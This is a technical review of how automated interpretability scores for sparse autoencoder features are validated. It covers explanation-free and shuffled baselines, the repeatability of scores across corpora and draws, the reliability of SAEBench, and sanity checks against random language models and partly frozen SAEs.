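For DAME, random guessing scores 16.7%, so a score of 64.1% is a lift of 47.4 percentage points. But random guessing is often too weak a baseline, so Chen recommends comparing against the best rule that ignores the explanation on the same test, and also repeating the test with shuffled explanations. The table applies this to the results above. Fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and simulation scores are correlations, so their lifts aren't comparable with each other.

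| Test and scorer | Real explanation | Best explanation-free rule | Shuffled explanation | Lift over the higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fuzzing, GPT-2 small, language models | 0.838 | 0.979 | Not tested | −0.141 |
| Stored fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B, language models | 0.794 | 0.981 | Not tested | −0.187 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-4 | 0.160 | 0.227 | Not tested | −0.067 |
| OpenAI simulation, Jev | 0.197 | 0.227 | 0.017 | −0.030 |
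| Repaired simulation, Jev | 0.331 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.316 |
| Repaired simulation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.175 |

A scorer can use the explanations and still have a negative lift. On OpenAI's data, Jev scored 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so it must have used them. The negative lift means that the test is too easy to pass without the explanations for the score to be strong evidence about them.

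Shuffling the explanations isn't a sufficient test either. It reduced the score of Chen's small trained model to 31% of its original value, which suggests that the model depended heavily on the explanations. Yet a model trained without any explanations reached 83%. A wrong explanation directs a scorer to the wrong words, so it can lower the score well below what a scorer can reach with no explanation. Shuffling is also an easy test to pass, since another feature's explanation is usually about something unrelated. The explanation of a similar feature would be a harder control.

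Researchers should choose their explanation-free rules before looking at the results, because if they try enough rules, one will fit by chance. They should also report how much the lift varies, since van der Ben and colleagues found that scores can change considerably with the texts and other settings.

DAME could use the same checks. In describing the main procedure, Zhang and Wang label the three texts A, B and C from highest to lowest activation, and give that order as the correct answer. They don't mention shuffling the texts there, although they did vary the positions in the test with 80 invented features. If the scorer always saw the texts in that order, it could score 100% by answering "A, B, C" every time, and a scorer that tended to repeat the order on the page would get a high score with any explanation. Rerunning the test with shuffled explanations would show whether this happened.

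## Checking that the scores repeat

A score's lift over a baseline is only useful if another random sample of texts would give about the same result. To test this, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly, changing one setting at a time, and compared the changes in score with the differences between types of SAE.

They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and four scores. Three were simulation, detection and fuzzing. The other was purity, which is high if a feature's strongest activations are on texts that fit the explanation. Four experiments each changed one setting:

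- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (which the SAEs were trained on), general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** five times, they picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activate a feature most strongly, then wrote and scored a new explanation.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- **Paraphrase:** they scored each explanation and three rewordings of it on the same texts.

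A fifth experiment kept these settings fixed and compared three types of SAE: the standard type, which uses a sparsity penalty; BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens; and Matryoshka, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

### Three measures of stability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

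$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between features and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. If the ICC is near 0, the differences between features in any one run are almost all noise. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and an ICC of at least 0.75 is good.

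Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give the classical way to estimate it from $k$ scores per feature:

$$\mathrm{ICC}\approx\frac{M_b-M_w}{M_b+(k-1)M_w}.$$

$M_w$ is the variance of a feature's own scores, averaged over features, and $M_b$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores. Suppose two draws give one feature scores of 0.9 and 0.7, another 0.5 and 0.7, and a third 0.4 both times. The average scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.04, so $M_b$ is 0.08. The features' own variances are 0.02, 0.02 and 0, so $M_w$ is 0.0133. The ICC is 0.0667/0.0933, or 0.71.

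Top-$k$ Jaccard lift shows whether the same features score highest each time. If $T$ and $T'$ are the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs, out of $N$ features, then

$$\text{lift}=\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}\Big/\frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

The second fraction is roughly the overlap expected between two random sets. For top tens drawn from 250 features, it is 10/490, or 0.020. Two top tens that share two features have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.111, and a lift of 5.4. Sharing one feature gives a lift of 2.6, and sharing all ten gives 49.

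Variance decomposition divides the variation in scores among its causes. Suppose one type of SAE scores 0.70 on one draw and 0.80 on another, while a second type scores 0.72 and 0.82. The averages for the two draws are 0.71 and 0.81, with a variance of 0.005. The averages for the two types are 0.75 and 0.77, with a variance of 0.0002. The draw therefore accounts for 0.005/0.0052, or 96%, of the variation, and the type of SAE for 4%.

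### Procedure against architecture

For every score and both models, the four procedural settings together account for far more of the variation than the SAE architecture does. The table gives the percentages.

| Score | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
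| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 59% for the effect of the draw on simulation, but the conclusion is the same.

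However, these percentages seem to describe the scores of individual features more than the averages that researchers use to compare dictionaries. On Pythia, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across SAE architectures. Those ranges are similar, yet in the table the corpus accounts for 60% of the variation and the architecture for 1%. This is probably because individual features' scores changed a lot between corpora, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Such changes can't be calculated between SAEs, because their features don't match.

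Even so, a difference between averages can be hard to attribute to the architecture. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the Matryoshka SAE. But the same BatchTopK SAE scored 0.62 in the explainer experiment, which apparently used the same corpus, explainer and scorer with a different random sample of features. The rankings also depend on which score is used. On Pythia, the standard SAE was ahead of the Matryoshka SAE by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the two were level on fuzzing.

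### Which scores repeat

The ICCs show how well each score holds up when one setting changes:

| Setting changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
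| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable score overall. It repeats well when the explainer or the wording changes, but poorly when the corpus or the sample does. Simulation is also stable when explanations are paraphrased, but with a new sample there is almost no agreement about which features score well. Fuzzing repeats poorly in every test, even when only the wording of the explanation changes. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it depends more on wording than on meaning and advise against relying on it alone.

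Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look more stable than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICCs on Pythia were similar for simulation (0.80), detection (0.87) and fuzzing (0.33), but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

The average score can stay steady while the highest-scoring features change a lot. Across the five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629. But the ten highest-scoring features from two draws had an average lift of 2.09, so they typically shared less than one feature. On Apertus the lift was 0.99, no better than chance. Someone who picks the ten best-explained features to study more closely would therefore pick almost entirely different ones after another draw.

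A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten either. When the explainer changed on Pythia, detection had an ICC of 0.75 but a lift of 2.56, which corresponds to one feature shared between the two top tens. Ties may be part of the reason. The detection test uses ten activating and ten non-activating texts for most features, so scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features can have the same score near the top.

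The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If each feature's texts were sampled independently, averages over this many features should vary by only about 0.02. The two models have different features, yet their averages rise and fall together, so something about each draw probably affected every feature in the same way. For example, the software may have picked texts at the same ranks for every feature, or listed them in the same order. Some of the instability in simulation scores may therefore be specific to this experiment.

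### When a low intraclass correlation misleads

Shifts that affect every feature lower the classical ICC, which van der Ben and colleagues used for draws. Liljequist and colleagues call the classical ICC misleading in such cases and recommend also reporting a version that ignores the shifts. The published averages and standard deviations imply that this version would be about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The shifts therefore explain the unstable averages, but not why the features change order.

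An ICC can also be low because the features' average scores barely differ. In the earlier example, suppose the three averages were 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, with the same changes between draws. The test would be just as noisy, with $M_w$ still at 0.0133, but $M_b$ would fall to 0.005 and the ICC would fall from 0.71 to −0.45. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes the same effect in brain scans, where recruiting people of more varied ages can raise the ICC without improving the measurement.

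A negative ICC can occur when scores vary too little between cases to detect consistent differences. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* gives this explanation for ICCs as low as −0.149 between two AI graders. Van der Ben and colleagues describe runs of simulation as agreeing less than they would by chance, but a negative ICC doesn't mean that.

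Small differences between features probably affect how well detection and fuzzing scores repeat here. Within each draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, or about one answer out of 20. With an average score near 0.61, independent errors on 20 texts would give even identical features a standard deviation of at least 0.065. The test was therefore too small to distinguish most features, whether or not they differ. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of about 0.76, so fuzzing may be more reliable in versions of the test that separate features better.

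The ICCs across corpora may also be low because a feature can respond to something common in code and rare in Wikipedia, in which case its scores should differ. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and general web pages, which are similar. They cite a simulation lift of 0.68 for that pair, although their table gives the same figure as the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia. The corpus also determines which features researchers can test. Requiring ten activating texts instead of one reduced the Apertus sample from 264 features to 130.

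The paper lists several other limits. All scores come from one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each model. Each condition covers only 100 to 267 features, and the experiments didn't test every combination of settings, so the variance percentages are approximate. Some of the ICCs are also very uncertain. For fuzzing with different explainers on Pythia, the estimate is 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.65.

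### Similar explanations with different scores

Comparing explanations takes much less work than scoring them again, so explanation similarity would be a convenient check on stability if it worked. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with the embedding model E5-small-v2 and with BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. The two measures gave similar results. The table shows the average cosine similarities beside the ICCs for simulation.

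| Setting changed | Similarity, Pythia | Similarity, Apertus | Simulation ICC, Pythia | Simulation ICC, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Draw | 0.892 | 0.878 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Paraphrase | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Explanations from different draws are more alike than explanations from different explainers, yet their simulation scores agree far less. In the clearest example, the explanations from five draws for one Pythia feature all described algebraic equations, with an average similarity of 0.964. Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Three of the five printed explanations are identical, and their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

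Similar explanations can get such different scores because a score also depends on the test texts. Suppose a scorer given the explanation "algebraic equations" predicts activations of 8, 9 and 10 for three texts full of equations. If the true activations are 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1. If another draw gives three texts with activations of 8, 7 and 6 and the scorer makes the same predictions, the correlation is −1. The same explanation fits all six texts, so a detection test would count all six as matches.

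Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The paper describes simulation as predicting the activation of each token, but the task in the printed instructions is to give one number per text. All the activating texts also came from the strongest 100, where differences in activation can be small and hard to predict from a short explanation.

Scores can also change when the texts stay the same. The paraphrases had an average similarity of about 0.94 and were scored on identical texts, but the ICCs for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27 because the scorer gave different answers to different wordings. Embedding similarity doesn't measure how another model will apply an explanation, so it can't predict these differences.

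With this embedding model, explanations that have almost nothing in common can have a similarity above 0.8. For one Apertus feature, the explanations from the four corpora were about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice, and assembly code. Their average similarity was 0.814, barely below the average of 0.824 for all Apertus features across corpora. Subtracting a baseline computed from shuffled pairs would help with this problem, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of the test texts.

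### Averages over a whole dictionary

Averages over many features can be far more stable than the scores of individual features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures, including the automated interpretability score.

The audit began by running each measure five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a different random seed each time. The average interpretability score was 0.839, with a standard deviation $s$ of only 0.004, or 0.5% of the score. Chanin calculates the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs, each scored once, as

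$$|\Delta|^*=t\,s\sqrt{2}\approx 2.78\times0.004\times1.41\approx0.016.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the noise in both scores, and $t$ is the cutoff for 95% confidence when $s$ comes from five runs. Three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, had similar noise.

This is consistent with the poor ICCs because each run averages 1,000 features, which divides independent noise by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.13 per feature would shrink to 0.004. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every feature in the same direction, and changing the seed doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different corpus, explainer or set of instructions. The threshold of 0.016 therefore applies only when those settings are the same for both SAEs. The threshold is also larger than it seems, because the test's useful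 range is only from 0.71 to 1.

Chanin also tested whether SAEBench's measures agree with the truth, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A good measure should rank the 35 SAEs trained on these activations by how well they recovered the known features. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can identify a concept, did this reasonably well, but two measures based on deleting features did not. One of them, which tests whether deleting features removes a misleading association, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The interpretability score's agreement with the truth remains untested because artificial activations have no text to explain.

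The interpretability score rose steadily as four SAEs of two types trained on 1.5 billion tokens, but it separated the SAEs less clearly than reconstruction error did. Differences between the four were 1.8 times as large as the random movement from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. If both kinds of variation followed a normal distribution, a ratio of 1.8 would put about five in six pairs in the right order, so Chanin seems too pessimistic in calling the choice of a winner from one checkpoint roughly a coin flip. However, each SAE had only one training run, so the ratio leaves out variation between seeds.

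A harder test used four variants of one type of SAE, each trained with three seeds. The variant accounted for 16% of the variation in the interpretability score, the training seed for 11%, and changes between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations with no real differences, the variant's share exceeded 10% about one time in fifty, so 16% is weak evidence that the variants differ on this score. The highest-scoring variant wasn't the same for all three seeds. Researchers often compare variants as similar as these, and one training run of each isn't enough to rank them by this score.

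In the audit, Chanin also shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each feature had the direction of another. The score stayed at 0.790, because the encoder alone determines when features are active. A perfectly repeatable score can therefore miss a fault that would make the features useless for changing the model's behaviour.

### Running a stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting a difference in scores. They recommend varying the draw first, because it takes the least work and often causes the most instability. With a few additions that follow from the problems above, the steps are:

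1. Use the same corpus, explainer, scorer, instructions and rule for choosing features for every dictionary.
2. Draw new texts about five times, independently for each feature, and write and score a new explanation each time. Then score one fixed explanation on all the test sets, to separate the effect of the texts from the effect of the explanation.
3. Calculate the ICC for each score and the Jaccard lift for each pair of draws. They suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2 as minimum requirements.
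4. Compare the average scores of the draws. If they differ by more than the number of features can explain, look for a shared cause and add a version of the ICC that ignores such shifts.
5. If the ICC is low, check how much the features' scores differ. If they barely differ, use more test texts or hard negatives before concluding that the score is unreliable.

A lift of 2 is a very lenient requirement. With 250 features, two top-ten lists with that lift share less than one feature on average, while sharing five would give a lift of about 16. Choosing individual features to study calls for a lift much higher than 2.

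Averaging over draws can make individual scores more reliable. If the draws are independent, averaging $m$ of them divides the noise variance by $m$, so the ICC of the average is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_m=\frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

Detection scores on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18 for one draw. Averaging five draws would raise it to about 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to 0.75. Averaging won't help simulation scores unless their ICC is clearly above zero.

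To compare whole dictionaries, researchers need to know how much the average score varies between runs. By Chanin's formula, five runs of each SAE lower the smallest reliable difference from 0.016 to about 0.006. If the claim is about a type of SAE rather than one dictionary, those runs should include several training seeds.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that covers the corpus and its size, the number of activating texts and how researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The scorer's name and version belong on the list too, since their study used a single scorer. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) points out that an ICC from limited data describes only the sample at hand, so it needs a confidence interval. Researchers who can make only one draw should state that as a limitation.

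## Checking scores against random models and random dictionaries

An explanation score can be consistent across repeated measurements and still measure something other than learning. Researchers often treat a high average score as evidence that a dictionary captures what a language model learned. If they are right, the score should fall when they remove the learning and leave everything else unchanged. Several controls test this, but they remove different things, so their results can seem to contradict each other.

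### What each control makes random

Before anyone writes an explanation, researchers train a language model on text and then train an SAE on the model's activations. A control can randomize the weights of either network, or only some of the SAE's weights.

| Control | Language model | SAE | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | Trained | Trained | Unrelated to the feature |
| Untrained SAE | Trained | Random | Written for the feature |
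| Random language model | Random | Trained on the random model's activations | Written for the feature |
| Partly frozen SAE | Trained | Some weights random, the rest trained | Written for the feature |

Scoring random explanations, such as the shuffled ones in Chen's tests, shows only whether the score depends on the explanation. Scoring an untrained SAE shows whether the SAE has to learn anything to get a high score, and using a random language model shows whether the language model has to learn anything.

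### Untrained SAEs score badly

In the oldest of these comparisons, from 2023, features found by sparse coding in one MLP layer of Pythia-70M had higher simulation scores than random directions in the same layer. Giving the random directions a threshold, so that only strong matches counted as activations, made no noticeable difference.

Paulo and colleagues later scored an SAE whose weights were still at their random starting values. Its median score was 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. The medians were 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE, and 0.51 on both tests for random explanations. Three quarters of the untrained SAE's features scored at most 0.60 for fuzzing, while three quarters of the trained SAE's features scored at least 0.67.

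The scores therefore depend on what the SAE has learned. A random direction usually picks up a little of many unrelated things, so no short explanation fits it well. But the language model was trained on text in both cases, so this control can't show whether the scores depend on its training.

### Random language models score well

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that directly. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each:

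- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with the weights it had before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output)
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs

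Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and kept 32 features active per token. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Detection results were similar. Heap and colleagues show the averages only in graphs, but they list scores for individual features. Sixteen features from the trained 6.9B model have AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.85. The first four features from the noise control have AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.57.

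The noise control, a trained model with no consistent link between a token and its vector, scored far worse than models that had learned nothing. So the score seems to depend much more on whether information about the tokens reaches the activations than on whether the model has learned to use it.

The gap in scores between the random versions and the trained model was widest in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier to classify. However, changing the number of features by a factor of eight on Pythia-160M had little effect on the scores, so dictionary size probably isn't the whole reason. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million didn't change the overall pattern either.

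Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Pythia-1B, training SAEs of about 16,000 features on either the finished model or its randomly initialized step-0 version. The detection-based interpretability score was only slightly higher for the finished model. The difference was clear in sparse probing, where the SAEs trained on the random model did about as well as the raw activations or worse.

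Sparse probing is also an imperfect control, because some of the gap between the SAEs reflects how much information the model's activations contain, not how well the SAE separates it into features. A classifier that used all the raw activations was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

### A measure that separated them

Heap and colleagues expected random models to have simpler features, so they measured how a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest texts. The token entropy is

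$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t .$$

It is 0 if the feature is active on only one token, such as "trainers", and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. For the 6.9B model, the two listed features from the first layer have entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, and the two from the last layer tested have 0.42 and 0.48. Entropy was generally lower in the random models and didn't rise in the same way. The features sampled from the random models respond to single words or fragments such as "papers", "Fest", "small" and "tasks", even in later layers.

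High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control's features had consistently high entropy but made no sense. Entropy and score together are more informative. In the random models, features that were active on more kinds of token had lower scores, but in the trained model some features had both high entropy and a high score. One of these, from layer 20, responds to the beginnings of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and has an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90.

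### How a random network preserves the structure of text

Text already has the kind of structure that SAEs look for. Only a few of the many possible words and topics occur at any point, so a short list of what is present describes the text well. Suppose the input to a layer is

$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of mostly zero values saying what is present, the columns of $D$ are the corresponding directions, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

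$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying by $W$ doesn't change the list $\mathbf{z}$. If "trainers" had the direction $\mathbf{d}$ before the multiplication, it has the direction $W\mathbf{d}$ afterwards, and an SAE can learn that direction instead. $W$ can be completely random.

Real models also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one hidden layer. SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than the input required, even when the input was Gaussian noise. A random network may therefore create sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

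Sparsity alone can't explain the high scores. The noise control's activations also pass through many layers, but its features score near chance. An explanation can score well only if the feature's activations correlate with something in the text.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features trained on 500 million tokens. They built three baselines:

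- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but after each training step the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity to its starting value has dropped below 0.8. The encoder learns.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions stay random. The SAE learns only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature becomes active.

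For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 random features from each SAE and then classified 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts per feature. The random baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing with a single feature, they scored 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. Korznikov and colleagues report similar results for causal editing.

These main comparisons don't all use the same baseline. The table gives averages over three training seeds for one type of SAE, BatchTopK. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

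| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The sparse probing score of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, but the Soft-Frozen Decoder came closest to the trained SAE on interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Random guessing scores 0.50 in sparse probing, so the random baselines do surprisingly well, but saying they "match" the trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 single-feature probing comparisons. Each interpretability score comes from a single training run.

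Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary can score well on sparse probing partly because it is large. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the test uses only the features that best predict the concept.

### What the frozen SAEs still learn

Chanin's test with shuffled decoder directions showed that the interpretability score depends only on the encoder. In both baselines with a restricted decoder, the encoder can still learn freely from a trained language model. The high scores of these baselines therefore show that a feature can be easy to explain even when its decoder direction is largely random, but not that random activation patterns are easy to explain.

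The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Suppose a feature starts in a random direction $\mathbf{r}$, and the concept it should represent has a direction $\mathbf{f}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$, both of length 1. The constraint allows

$$\mathbf{v}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f},$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction and 0.6 to the concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, similarities between random directions have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations from chance.

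Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the starting directions have almost no chance of being within 0.8 of a given concept. That rules out learning the concept's exact direction but allows a strong partial match. They also tried stricter limits, but don't report the interpretability score for them. At 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

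The Frozen Decoder isn't entirely random either, because its main version draws directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, which reflects some of what the model learned. With uniformly random directions, explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

The Frozen Encoder is the closest of the three to Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE, because its activation patterns come from random directions. Its interpretability results are also much weaker, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. One of those features responds to a recognisable concept, but a dictionary with 73,728 random detectors should have some good matches. The learned thresholds may help by limiting each feature to the few texts that best match its direction.

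The results are consistent once we account for what each encoder could learn. The encoder learned nothing in the untrained SAE, which scored about 0.55, and only thresholds in the Frozen Encoder. It learned freely in the SAEs that scored almost as well as the fully trained one, and also in Heap and colleagues' SAEs, though there it learned from the activations of a random model. Heap and colleagues found further evidence that the SAE's own training matters, since SAEs trained on only a million tokens from Pythia-1B scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones.

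### Good reconstruction without the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, then looked for a close match to each true direction.

In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

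Those percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. The SAEs recovered mostly the most common features. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about

$$1-10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activations. The most common 9% therefore account for about 59% of the activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses most of the rare features can still reconstruct the activations fairly well.

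The results of a second version are harder to explain this way, because every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovered only 3, yet the three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the true features. These artificial activations, like Chanin's, can't be used to test explanation scores. TopK's advantage also didn't appear on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

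### Replies from SAE researchers

Researchers who work on SAEs discussed the random-model result in an online thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One person replied that the comparison wasn't new. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't explain these features. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

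Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study on scaling SAEs, blamed the evaluation methods and said he would bet strongly that features from random models are much worse. Another participant pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to explain, since "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The average score could therefore stay high even if the random model had no complex features.

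These replies support SAEs more than they support the scores. If features from random models are much worse but score about the same, the scores fail to detect the difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

### Structure in the text or an easy test

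The high scores may be correct because a random model does have features for words such as "trainers" and the explanations describe them accurately. In that case, the score is valid evidence about when the feature is active, but not about what the model learned. Alternatively, the tests may be so easy that even poor explanations pass, which would lead to different predictions.

| Test | If the structure of text explains the scores | If the tests are too easy | Result |
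|---|---|---|---|
| Break the link between tokens and activations | Scores near chance | Scores still fairly high | Near chance |
| Use an untrained SAE | Low scores | Scores still fairly high | About 0.55 |
| Inspect features from random models | Clear, simple patterns | Often no clear pattern | Mostly single tokens in the printed samples |
| Score random models against hard negatives | Scores hold up | Scores fall | Not yet tested |

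The first three results favour the structure of text as the explanation. The noise control also makes it less likely that cues in the test layout produced the high fuzzing scores, because a scorer that relied on those cues should have done well on the noise control too.

Some explanations do pass too easily. The explanation of one feature in the first layer of the trained 6.9B model has an AUROC of 0.96. It describes words starting with "Re", often indicating repetition, return or renewal, but the texts listed for the feature contain names such as Kreep, Kreikas and Kreber. Another feature responds to part of "Procter" in "Procter & Gamble". Its explanation mentions only short fragments of words, often function words, prefixes or suffixes, yet it scores 0.71. So both readings are partly right. The structure of text gives random models features that are easy to explain, and an easy test accepts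 explanations that are loose or wrong.

Harder tests could put random models ahead of trained ones. Suppose the hard negatives contain the same word in a different context. A feature in a random model might respond to every use of "trainers", so no such negatives would exist and its score would stay high. A feature in a trained model might respond to "trainers" only when it means shoes, and an explanation that misses this condition would lose points.

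A fairer comparison would test whether the trained model's features are easier to explain than the random model's features with the same token entropy. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that they would be, at least among high-entropy features. The choice of data also matters. They cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way most words are, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on.

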